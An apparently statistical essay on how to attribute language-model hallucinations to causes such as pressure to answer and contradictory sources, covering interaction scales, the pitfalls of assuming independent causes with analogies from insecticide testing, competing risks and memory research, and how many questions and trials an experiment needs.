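If the team has already decided on an order, it doesn't need the average. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide a total according to one chosen order. Cleaning up the contradictory documents first prevents 30 points of hallucination, and relaxing the form afterwards prevents another 25. The Shapley rule is more useful for summarizing the two causes when there is no natural order, but its equal split of the interaction is a convention that the experiment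 provides no evidence for.

### What each rule counts

The three rules disagree because they treat jointly caused errors differently. In Kenneth Rothman's 1976 sufficient-component-cause model, a disease occurs when all the causes in a combination are present. *Educational note* points out that one cause can belong to several combinations.

If neither cause ever prevents an error, we can sort the 60 hallucinations per 100 trials in the same way. Some would occur with neither cause, some need only pressure, some need only contradiction, some need both, and some need either one. The table shows two possible divisions.

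| What it takes to produce the error | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 5 | 5 |
| Pressure, with or without contradiction | 25 | 10 |
| Contradiction, with or without pressure | 15 | 0 |
| Either cause | 0 | 15 |
| Both causes together | 15 | 30 |

Both divisions produce the rates in the example. With pressure alone, for instance, division A gives 5 + 25 = 30 errors and division B gives 5 + 10 + 15 = 30. Even unlimited trials of the four versions would not show which division is right, because each trial runs under only one version. The interaction of 15 is the number of errors that need both causes minus the number that either cause could produce alone, so the interaction can be small even when there are many errors of both kinds.

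Adding pressure to a clean prompt produces the errors that need only pressure and those that either cause could produce. Removing pressure from the full version prevents the errors that need only pressure and those that need both causes, but not those that either cause could produce, since the contradiction is still there. The Shapley rule credits pressure with all the errors that need only pressure and half the errors in each shared group, which comes to 32.5 in either division.

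The assumption that neither cause ever prevents an error can fail. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, a user's insistence on a wrong answer raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the passages didn't contain the answer. Some of those abstentions may have replaced errors. If such insistence causes errors in some trials and prevents them in others, its measured effect is only the errors caused minus the errors prevented.

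### When an interaction depends on the scale

The interaction of 15 points means the causes together raise the hallucination rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. The same four rates can give the opposite result on another scale. Many statistical programs analyse odds, and the odds of a hallucination are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Version | Hallucination rate | Odds |
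|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 0.053 |
| Pressure alone | 30% | 0.43 |
| Contradiction alone | 20% | 0.25 |
| Both | 60% | 1.50 |

Pressure alone multiplies the odds by 8.14, and contradiction alone multiplies them by 4.75. If the two factors multiplied, the odds with both causes would be 2.04, or a rate of 67%. The observed rate is 60%, so the two causes together raise the odds by less than the product of their separate effects.

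An interaction can also be present on one scale and absent on another. If the rate with both causes were 67%, there would be no interaction in odds but an interaction of 22 percentage points. If it were 45%, there would be no interaction in percentage points but a strong negative interaction in odds. Assuming that the causes act independently gives another prediction for this rate. Percentage points are usually the best choice for attribution because they correspond to numbers of errors, but anyone who reports an interaction should name the scale.

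### From the four versions to an observed rate

These contributions divide the 60% rate in the version with both causes, which may be rare in practice. To divide the rate that users see, the experimenter also has to know how often each combination occurs. Suppose that 70% of real prompts contain neither cause, 10% contain only pressure, 10% contain only a contradiction and 10% contain both. The overall hallucination rate is then

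$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 60 = 14.5\%.$$

Removing pressure everywhere would lower the error rate to 8%, preventing 45% of the errors instead of 67%. Removing contradictions would lower it to 10%, preventing 31% instead of 50%. The four rates come from the experiment, but the weights have to come from a sample of real prompts.

### Attributing errors to the prompt or the model

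Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to determine whether hallucinations come from the prompt or the model. They ran five open models with five styles of prompt. Their measure of prompt sensitivity is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate $H_i$ under each style and its mean rate $\bar{H}$:

$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |H_i - \bar{H}|.$$

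A second measure, model variability, does the same across models for a fixed prompt. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a model "prompt-dominant" if its sensitivity is high and its variability is low, "model-dominant" if the reverse is true, and "mixed-origin" if both are high. LLaMA 2 counts as prompt-dominant, with a sensitivity of 0.091 and a variability of 0.045, while DeepSeek counts as model-dominant, with 0.060 and 0.080.

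Like explained variation, these scores miss any pressure to answer that all five styles share. They also can't separate causes within the prompt. The four rates in the invented example have a prompt sensitivity of 16.25 percentage points, which would stay the same if the rates for pressure and contradiction were swapped. The style that Anh-Hoang and colleagues call vague or misleading includes the prompt "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?" This prompt contains a contradiction, so the style's high hallucination rate (38%, against 18% for step-by-step prompts) may not come from vagueness.

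The labels depend on whether a model's scores are high or low relative to the medians of the five models, so some models will count as high even if all the scores are small. Mistral 7B falls just below both medians, which should leave it unclassified, but the published table lists it as mixed-origin. The paper also reports hallucination rates for GPT-4 but includes GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate.

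Anh-Hoang and colleagues try to measure interaction with a "joint attribution score". For each combination of prompt and model, they take the difference between the hallucination rate and the model's average, and multiply it by the difference between the rate and the prompt's average. They then average these products and rescale the result. They interpret a positive score as a sign that prompt and model amplify each other. But the main effects cancel out in the averaging, leaving the mean of the squared interactions, which is positive whether the two amplify or dampen each other. The formula for $I$ subtracts rates instead, so its sign distinguishes the two cases.

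### Crossing two remedies

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two remedies, separately and together, rather than two causes. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate, a program that blocks a reply with too little support, meaning that the average of three scores is below 0.45. The scores, each between 0 and 1, measure how well three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased, and what share of the reply's words appear in the supplied text.

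Hintsanen tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions in five groups of ten. In one group, two sources contradicted each other. In another, the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rates for these two groups.

| | No remedy | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Demand for a confident answer | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

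The gate did badly on conflicting sources because the model kept giving the same side's answer, and that answer appeared in the text. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore poor evidence that a prompt contains no contradiction.

The Shapley rule can also divide credit between remedies. With conflicting sources, the instruction lowers the hallucination rate by 100 points if it is added first and by 70 if it is added after the gate, so its average contribution is 85 points and the gate's is 15. Hintsanen concludes that nearly eliminating hallucination required both remedies, but the instruction alone achieved 0% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o over all 50 questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced the number of hallucinations from three to two.

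These figures don't show what caused the hallucinations. The gate acts after the model has written its reply, so the 15 points measure how well the gate filters replies. The conflicts and the demands occur in separate sets of questions, so their combined effect is unknown. Any answer to a question with conflicting sources counted as a hallucination, so the 100% rate means only that the model never abstained.

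### The closest test of pressure and contradiction

No published experiment appears to have measured hallucination on the same questions in all four versions, with pressure to answer and contradiction as the two causes. Pagadala and colleagues crossed wrong answers in the conversation with the amount of evidence. Guo and Cui crossed evidence with pressure towards a particular conclusion, but measured changes in judgment rather than hallucinations. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting sources, first with a forced choice and then with the added option "Can't be answered". Even with that option, most models chose an answer in the majority of cases. This comparison varies the pressure but always includes a contradiction, so it lacks the two versions without one.

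Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* that together provide all four versions, although they don't combine the two. They gave Qwen2.5-7B four numbered statements, told it that later statements replace earlier ones, and asked 74 questions. In one version, the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, an obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. An early prompt encouraged the answer "UNKNOWN", while the final prompt asked only for the shortest possible answer phrase. In the table, "goalie" counts as correct where the expected answer was "goaltender".

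| Version | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "UNKNOWN" encouraged, no obsolete fact | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| "UNKNOWN" encouraged, obsolete fact | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| Short answer requested, no obsolete fact | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Short answer requested, obsolete fact | 33 | 41 | 0 |

The final prompt caused no errors by itself, but added 14 when the statements conflicted. The interaction is therefore 14 of 74 questions, or 19 percentage points. With both causes present, returning to the early prompt would prevent 34% of the 41 errors, and removing the obsolete fact would prevent all of them. The Shapley rule assigns 7 of the errors to pressure and 34 to the contradiction. With the obsolete fact present, the early prompt, which encouraged "UNKNOWN", produced 14 fewer errors than the final prompt but also 24 fewer correct answers.

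These numbers illustrate the method better than they measure hallucination. Poikarayil and colleagues didn't design the two prompts as a matched pair, so the prompts may differ in more than the pressure they apply. They also used the same 74 questions to develop the final prompt and ran each version only once per question. With the final prompt, the larger Qwen3-14B made 9 errors instead of 41, so the shares probably vary a lot between models.

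The biggest difficulty is deciding which answers count as errors, because the newest statements are often false in the real world and the obsolete ones true. One list gives Harare as the capital of France, and the grader marks "Paris" as an error. Many of the 41 errors are therefore true statements that break the rule about newer facts. Even the versions without an obsolete fact contradict what the model learned in training. To separate these effects, Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing which statement is newer. Retesting both prompts with those changes would come close to the missing experiment.

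## What goes wrong when the causes are assumed to be independent

A crossed design takes a lot of work, and an experimenter sometimes can't build all the versions. The experimenter can easily calculate the missing rates by assuming that the causes act independently, but the results can be badly wrong. Independence here means that knowing whether pressure would produce an error on a given trial doesn't help predict whether a contradiction would. Whether repeated trials of one prompt are independent of each other is a separate question.

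### A formula from insecticide testing

Let $a$ be the probability that pressure would produce an error on a trial, and $b$ the probability that a contradiction would. The model avoids an error only if neither cause produces one. If the causes are independent, the chance of that is $(1-a)(1-b)$, so the hallucination rate with both causes is

$$R = 1-(1-a)(1-b) = a + b - ab.$$

If $a$ is 40% and $b$ is 50%, the combined rate under independence is 70%. Adding the two would give 90%, because addition double-counts the 20% of trials on which either cause alone would have produced a hallucination.

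Entomologists have used the same reasoning for a century. Some insects die during a test whether or not anyone sprays them, so the raw death rate exaggerates the effect of the spray. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, introduced the standard correction. If 10% of unsprayed insects die and 55% of sprayed ones do, the correction divides the extra 45 points by the 90% that would have lived, and credits the spray with killing 50%. This is the formula above solved for $b$:

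$$b = \frac{R-a}{1-a}.$$

The 50% describes the spray's effect on all the insects only if those about to die anyway were as easy to poison as the others. That seems doubtful for sickly insects.

In the invented example of founding years, the hallucination rate was 5% with neither cause, 30% with pressure alone, 20% with contradiction alone and 60% with both. Correcting for the 5% background gives pressure an effect of 25/95, or 26%, and contradiction an effect of 15/95, or 16%. Independence then predicts a combined rate of

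$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.737 \times 0.842 \approx 41\%.$$

The actual rate is 60%, so the formula misses nearly a third of the errors.

The formula does more harm when experimenters use it to estimate the error rate of a version they didn't run. An experimenter who had only the error rates for pressure alone (30%) and for both causes together (60%) would calculate an effect of (60 − 30)/70, or 43%, for contradiction. The contradiction-only version gives 16%. If contradiction never prevents an error, the 43% is the share of trials error-free under pressure alone that become errors when the contradiction is added. It is a mistake to apply that figure to prompts without pressure.

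### What two rates can establish

Suppose the error rate is 50% with both causes present and 30% with pressure alone, and every error needs only one of the two causes. The error rate with contradiction alone then depends on how often each cause would have produced an error on its own in the same trial.

| Relation between the causes | Trials on which either would be enough | Contradiction alone |
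|---|---|---|
| They never produce errors on the same trial | 0% | 20% |
| They are independent | 8.6% | 28.6% |
| Contradiction would produce every error that pressure does | 30% | 50% |

All three rows fit the two measured rates exactly, and so does every case in between. In general, $b$ can lie anywhere from $R-a$ to $R$, and running more trials of the same two versions won't narrow that range. Yet removing the pressure would prevent 60% of the errors in the top row, 43% in the middle row and none in the bottom row.

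Even the wide range is valid only if each error needs just one cause, which isn't true in the invented example. With error rates of 30% under pressure alone and 60% under both causes, the range for contradiction alone would be 30% to 60%, but the measured rate is 20%. Pressure alone and contradiction alone can account for at most 45 errors per 100 trials (30 plus 20, minus the 5 that occur anyway), so at least 15 of the 60 errors must need both causes. Overlap can't explain these 15 errors, because it only lowers the combined rate.

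If errors can require both causes, the lower end of the range falls to zero. The upper end is also unreliable if a cause sometimes prevents errors. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, a user's insistence may have prevented errors by making the model abstain.

### Why a good fit does not confirm independence

A model that assumes the causes are independent can fit the data closely without being likely to be true. Statisticians know this from studying competing risks, the several causes of death to which one animal or person is exposed.

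To work out how long an animal would have lived if only one cause of death existed, statisticians imagine that it has a hidden age of death for each cause and dies at the earliest of them. The records contain only that earliest age and its cause. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that however the hidden ages are really related, some set of independent hidden ages would produce exactly the same records.

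To construct the hidden ages, we take the rate at which surviving animals die of each cause at each age, and pretend that this rate would be the same if the other causes did not exist. We then make the hidden ages independent of one another. They reproduce the records because we took their death rates from the records.

Tsiatis illustrated the danger with two causes whose hidden ages are related. In one version, the probability that the two ages exceed $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

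$$e^{-0.1t_1 - 0.2t_2 - 0.02t_1t_2}.$$

If only the first cause existed, 37% of the animals would be alive at age 10. The calculation that assumes independence gives 14%, even though it fits the records perfectly. Tsiatis remarks that researchers had often ended their papers pleased with such a fit, though it was no evidence that the causes were independent.

The same problem arises with a machine that can fail in two ways, which Bedford and Meilijson describe in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. They credit Peterson with the tightest limits that the records alone place on each way of failing. The 20% to 50% range above is a simple version of such limits.

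Hallucinations are harder to analyze than deaths in one respect, because a false answer comes without a recorded cause. Suppose a perfect grader could label the cause of each one, and found that in 100 trials pressure caused 30 errors and contradiction caused 20. The labels still wouldn't show how many of those 30 errors the contradiction would have caused without the pressure.

A crossed design avoids part of this problem because it removes the causes, so its four rates can disprove the independence formula, but they can't confirm it. If the version with both causes had given 41%, the formula would have matched. Yet the same four rates would arise if 5 errors needed neither cause, 10 needed pressure, 15 could come from either cause and 11 needed both. Overlap and joint causation would then both be large, but their effects on the total would happen to cancel out.

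Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, show that for two standard families of survival models, adding explanatory variables about each case overturns the negative result under certain conditions. For hallucination, one such variable might be the number of documents in a prompt. But the answer then depends on choosing the right family of models, so an experimenter who can switch a cause off should do that instead.

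### Averaging over unlike questions

Causes can also look dependent when they aren't. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy to disturb and half are robust. Within each question, pressure and contradiction are exactly independent, and there are no background errors.

| | Pressure alone | Contradiction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the questions | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| The other half | 10% | 10% | 19% |
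| Average | 45% | 45% | 57.5% |

Someone who saw only the averages would put 45% and 45% into the formula and predict a combined rate of 70%. The true rate is 57.5%, so the causes would seem to interfere with each other, though they don't on any question. Working backwards is worse, because from a combined rate of 57.5% and a pressure rate of 45%, the formula gives contradiction an effect of 23%, about half its real size.

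The error equals the covariance of $a$ and $b$, which measures how far they rise and fall together across questions:

$$\bar R = 1-(1-\bar a)(1-\bar b) - \mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

Here both rates are 35 points above average on half the questions and 35 points below on the other half, so the covariance is $0.35^2$, or 12.25 points. If the questions most sensitive to pressure were the least sensitive to contradiction, the covariance would be negative. Each question would have one rate of 80% and one of 10%. The combined rate would be 82%, but the prediction from the averages would still be 70%, so the causes would seem to reinforce each other. Toxicologists worry about the same problem with mixtures of two poisons, which kill fewer insects than the formula predicts if the same insects are sensitive to both.

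Averaging over questions distorts the comparison with a product of probabilities, so more trials only make the wrong answer more precise. Morey and colleagues (2008) report this for experiments on human memory, where pooling dissimilar items distorted the estimates however much data there was. The interaction in percentage points is safer because it involves only addition and subtraction, so the average of the questions' interactions equals the interaction of the averages.

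### The precedent in memory research

Psychologists have argued over the independence assumption since the 1990s. They wanted to split correct answers on a memory test between conscious recollection and an automatic sense of familiarity. This problem resembles hallucination more closely than the problems in epidemiology do. Neither memory process can be observed in the answer itself, and the same is true of pressure and contradiction when a language model gives a false answer.

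Larry Jacoby's 1991 process-dissociation procedure uses one test in which the two processes work together and another in which they work against each other. *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) describes the original experiment, in which people read one list of words and then heard another. In the inclusion test, they were to call a word "old" if it came from either list. In the exclusion test, they were to call it "old" only if they had heard it, and to reject any word they remembered reading.

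Consider a word that someone read. In the inclusion test, they will accept it if they recollect it, with probability $R$, or if it feels familiar, with probability $F$. (In this part of the section $R$ stands for recollection, following the psychologists.) In the exclusion test, they will accept it only if it feels familiar and they fail to recollect it. If the two processes are independent,

$$\text{Inclusion} = R + F - RF, \qquad \text{Exclusion} = F - RF = F(1-R).$$

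Subtracting the second from the first gives $R$. Dividing the exclusion score by $1-R$ gives $F$, and this division is another form of Abbott's correction.

A later version of the procedure, in which people studied words and then completed stems such as "wat–", gave appealing results. *In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) reports that distracting people while they studied lowered the estimate of recollection from 0.25 to zero, but left the estimate of automatic influence, called $A$ in this version, almost unchanged at 0.47 and 0.46. One would expect this if attention matters only for conscious memory.

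One could do the same with a language model by giving it a passage that states either the right answer or a wrong one. Suppose it answers correctly in 80% of trials with the helpful passage and repeats the wrong answer in 30% of trials with the misleading one. Suppose also that either its own knowledge or the helpful passage is enough for a correct answer, and that it follows the misleading passage only when its knowledge doesn't determine the answer. Its knowledge then determines the answer in 80% − 30% = 50% of trials, and the passage would do so in 30/50, or 60%, of the rest. Extending that 60% to all trials requires independence, which would fail if the model followed passages less readily on topics it knew well.

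*Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation* (Curran and Hintzman, 1995) makes much the same objection. In its stem-completion experiments, showing words for longer raised the estimate of recollection, as expected, but lowered the estimate of automatic memory. There is no obvious reason why longer study should make a word come to mind less easily. Curran and Hintzman also found correlations between the two processes, and concluded that assuming independence had created a spurious effect.

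In a hypothetical example, half the words are easy and half are hard. Automatic memory produces 80% of the easy words and 20% of the hard ones, however long people study them.

| | Recollection, easy words | Recollection, hard words | Average exclusion score | Estimated automatic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short study | 20% | 0% | 42% | 47% |
| Long study | 80% | 20% | 16% | 32% |

The true average for automatic memory is 50% in both rows. After long study, people recollect most of the easy words and exclude them, so the remaining words are mainly hard ones that rarely come to mind. This lowers the formula's estimate of automatic memory, even though automatic memory has not weakened.

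Jacoby and colleagues replied that even extremely high correlations between items would probably have trivial effects in practice, and about the same effect in every condition. The invented case does use unusually large differences between words. Jacoby and colleagues thought it more likely that Curran and Hintzman had used the procedure outside the conditions it was designed for. Later experiments gave this some support. The paradoxical drop appeared when the instructions encouraged people to think of any completion and then check whether they recognized it, but not when the instructions encouraged them to retrieve the studied word directly.

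In their reply, Yonelinas and Jacoby accept that independence sometimes fails, and restrict the procedure to experiments they say are designed to satisfy it. They also discuss a proposal by Buchner and colleagues to drop the assumption and estimate only how often a word feels familiar when recollection has failed. This avoids relying on a doubtful claim but, as Yonelinas and Jacoby point out, it doesn't measure familiarity's overall contribution. The 43% estimate for contradiction under pressure has the same limitation.

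Defenders of the procedure relied heavily on the stability of $A$. If a change known to affect only conscious memory moves $R$ and leaves $A$ alone, the split appears to be working. The evidence was mixed, however. In *Consequences of violating the assumption of independence in the process dissociation procedure*, Russo, Cullis and Parkin (1998) reported three experiments in which processing words more deeply raised $R$ but lowered $A$. In *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*, Hirshman (1998) argued that even a stable $A$ wouldn't establish independence. If people who do better on the inclusion test also do better at excluding words, the numerator and denominator of the formula for $A$ fall together, so $A$ can stay steady even when independence fails.

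Hirshman also identified the underlying difficulty. Two test scores can determine two unknowns, $R$ and $A$, but allowing the processes to be related adds a third, and two scores are not enough to determine all three. The experimenter who has only the 30% and 60% hallucination rates has the same problem.

### Why pressure and contradiction are probably related

Hallucination gives a more specific reason to doubt independence than the memory literature does, because a contradiction between sources may lead to a false answer only when the model has to choose one version. If it can report both founding years, or say that the sources disagree, the contradiction is harmless. In the extreme case, neither the contradiction nor the requirement to choose causes any errors alone, so the formula predicts a combined error rate of zero, but together they could produce any rate.

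Poikarayil and colleagues' two prompts fit a milder version of this. The short-answer request alone caused no errors and the obsolete fact alone caused 27, so if their effects were independent, the two together should have caused 27, but they caused 41. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model can represent both conflicting answers internally even when it states only one, which might explain why the pressure to answer briefly matters so much here.

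But models also choose between conflicting answers when they don't have to. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave two models incompatible specifications of the same task and allowed them to answer "uncertain". Over 13,200 trials each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave neither of the conflicting answers in about 6% of trials, and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. Models differ greatly in how likely they are to decline to choose. When *Whose Facts Win?* offered the option "Can't be answered" for two conflicting tables without named sources, Qwen2.5-32B gave that option an average probability of 59.4%, and OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%.

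These low rates may mean that contradiction causes errors without pressure, or that a sentence permitting abstention removes little of the pressure that training built in. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because models responded only weakly to stated penalties for errors. If it is right, most experiments have no version free of pressure, and their "contradiction alone" rates already include errors that need both causes.

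Shared causes could also make the two mechanisms affect the same questions. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models passages that contradicted facts the models reliably got right, and asked for a short justification followed by an answer. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Psychology passages misled the models most often, and responses to them flagged the conflict least often. Luo and colleagues suggest that a very plausible falsehood makes models less likely both to resist it and to disclose the conflict.

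A hallucination, in the sense used here, requires both adopting the false answer and expressing no doubt. Suppose a model adopts the false answer in 60% of trials and mentions no conflict in 67%. If the two were independent, the hallucination rate would be 40%, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. Luo and colleagues found that every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it flagged the conflict, so the true rate would probably be above 40%.

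Training may also strengthen both mechanisms at once. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for individual units whose activity distinguished false answers from correct ones on trivia questions. Using fewer than one unit in a thousand, they could classify 70–84% of the answers correctly, compared with 56–68% using randomly chosen units. When they amplified these units, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading passage and give in to a user who expressed doubt. The units also predicted false answers in versions of the models that had only been pretrained, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the units arise in pretraining.

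They interpret this as a single tendency to comply at the expense of the truth. If so, a model with more of it would be more vulnerable to both a demanding form and a false document. The evidence is only suggestive, because multiplying a unit's activity by up to three may disturb the model in ways that don't occur naturally, and in some tests compliance rose and fell irregularly. Still, it makes independence an odd default assumption. Independence is also an odd assumption for the categories in PRISM, which Wu and colleagues call independent although the models' rankings on them were partly correlated.

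The combined error rate tends to be lower than the formula for independent causes predicts when the same questions are vulnerable to both causes, but higher when errors occur only when both causes are present. An experimenter therefore can't correct for dependence by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

### When independence is a reasonable start

Assuming independence is still better than adding the rates, which can produce totals above 100%, and it gives a definite prediction that an experiment can refute. For example, if a pesticide mixture kills more insects than the formula predicts, researchers take that as a sign that one chemical strengthens the other.

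Assuming independence barely distorts the combined error rate when both causes have low rates and each error needs only one cause. If the causes produce errors at rates $a$ = 4% and $b$ = 2%, the combined rate must lie between 4% and 6% whatever the overlap, and the independence formula, $a + b - ab$, gives 5.9%. These bounds no longer hold if some errors need both causes, because two causes with small separate effects may have a large joint effect.

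*What Mistakes Disclose* (Payne, 2008) makes a broader case for it, arguing that every method of separating processes assumes something, and that the usual alternative in psychology, treating one test as purely automatic and another as purely controlled, is almost certainly false. Payne cites experiments in which people saw a face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Hurrying them lowered the estimate of control but not of automatic bias, while the race of the face affected the estimate of bias but not of control. Payne argues that if the two processes were strongly correlated, changing one would probably change the other. These results reasonably support the method in that task, though Hirshman's objection applies here too.

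Hirshman proposes collecting enough data to compare a model that assumes independence with one that doesn't. With a background rate and two causes, the independence model has three unknowns. A crossed design gives four rates, which leaves one comparison for testing the model. In the invented example, that comparison is between 41% and 60%. Crossing three levels of pressure with three levels of contradiction would give nine rates for five unknowns, leaving four comparisons. These might show that the formula works under mild pressure and fails only when the form forbids blanks.

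A dependent model may also assume a particular order of events. Payne describes models in which an automatic response takes over only when control fails, and others in which control operates only after the person has inhibited the automatic response. The first kind fits the gun experiments better, and the second fits tests in which people name the color of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. For hallucination, an experimenter could compare a model in which pressure and contradiction each produce errors with one in which contradiction creates two candidate answers and pressure determines whether the language model states only one of them. If the second model is right, contradiction without pressure should often lead to abstentions or two-sided answers, so the experimenter should record those separately from correct answers.

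If a version is missing and nobody can run it, researchers should report a range. With only the 30% and 60% rates, that range is 30–60% for contradiction alone if each error needs one cause, and 0–60% if some may need both. The independence estimate can appear beside the range, labeled as an assumption. Readers can see from a range that wide that the missing version is worth running.

To avoid the pooling error, the experimenter should estimate $a$ and $b$ for each question before combining anything. With few trials per question, these estimates will be rough, and using them in a product or ratio creates further errors. Morey and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which give every item its own values but assume the values come from a common distribution, so that estimates for items with little data also draw on data from the others. The experimenter can also use such a model to estimate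 whether the questions most sensitive to pressure are also the most sensitive to contradiction.

Some questions will contribute little to any of these tests. If pressure alone produces errors in 98% of trials, adding a contradiction can raise the rate by at most two percentage points, and independence, complete overlap and joint necessity all predict nearly the same combined rate. For this reason, Payne advises choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. In a hallucination experiment, that means weakening the pressure or the contradiction until each causes errors in only some trials.

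## How many questions and trials are needed

The founding-year example treated its rates of 5%, 30%, 20% and 60% as exact. A real experiment has a limited number of trials, so the experimenter has to work out how far the true rates could be from the observed ones.

Suppose a model hallucinates in 3 of 10 trials of one question. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/m}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of hallucinations and $m$ is the number of trials, which gives 2% to 58% here. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor in small samples. If the model hallucinated in none of the ten trials, the interval would have zero width, even though ten trials can't prove that the model never hallucinates on this question.

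The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates $p$ are compatible with the data, using the spread that each $p$ would itself produce:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

If a model makes 3 errors in 10 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its error rate is 11% to 60%. With 30 errors in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 22% to 40%. If a model makes no errors in 10 trials, its true error rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate makes no errors in 10 trials 5% of the time. Ruling out rates above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without an error.

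Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmark results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation, but for benchmarks with many questions, so this advice conflicts with the simulation results less than it seems to. Most hallucination experiments are small enough that Wilson or Bayesian intervals are the safer choice, and using them has no real drawback.

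### More questions or more repeats

An interval for one question says nothing about other questions. To estimate an average hallucination rate $R$, the experimenter runs $n$ questions $m$ times each, and chance enters in two places. The experimenter might happen to pick hard questions, and the model might happen to err more often than usual on the questions picked. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true rates between questions, and $\mu_w$ the average of $p(1-p)$ over questions, which measures the randomness of a single trial. The variance of the estimated average is then

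$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{m}\right).$$

More repeats shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. The same formula looks more familiar in terms of the within-question correlation $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)$, which is 0 if all questions have the same rate and 1 if the model always or never errs on each question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{R(1-R)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

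Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 50 questions, 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 trials are as informative as about 95 independent ones. The table shows other ways to allocate 1,000 trials when the true average is 30%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

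| Questions | Trials each | Worth in independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 10.3 points |

At this correlation, 50 questions are equivalent to at most 100 independent trials, no matter how many times each question is repeated. Five repeats per question are already equivalent to 83 independent trials.

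The correlation may be higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. At their median correlation of 0.74, the 1,000 trials on 50 questions would give about as much information as 66 independent trials. They tested code rather than factual answers, and at a fairly low temperature, so other experiments may find that answers to the same question vary more.

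The $\sigma_b^2$ term is needed only if the experimenter wants to know about questions in general. Someone who cares only about these 50 questions, perhaps because they are the ones a company's customers ask, can drop it. The standard error with 20 trials per question then falls from 4.7 points to 1.0. Pooling all 1,000 trials as if they were independent gives 1.4, which is too small for questions in general and too large for these 50. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was likewise about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

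Repeats do make sense when questions are expensive. If finding and checking a new question costs as much as $c$ trials, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,c}$$

trials per question, which is a rearrangement of a formula that Zhou and colleagues give. With a correlation of 0.5 and questions that cost 25 trials each, that comes to five. One also needs at least two trials per question to estimate the correlation at all. In their data, two or three were enough.

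A pilot for this purpose should still contain many different questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) counted the brands that models recommended when asked the same question repeatedly. When it asked three models 250 questions five times each, differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 84% of the variance, and two runs were enough for a high standard of reliability. When it used only five wordings of one question, it estimated that 56 runs were needed, with an uncertainty range of 19 to infinity.

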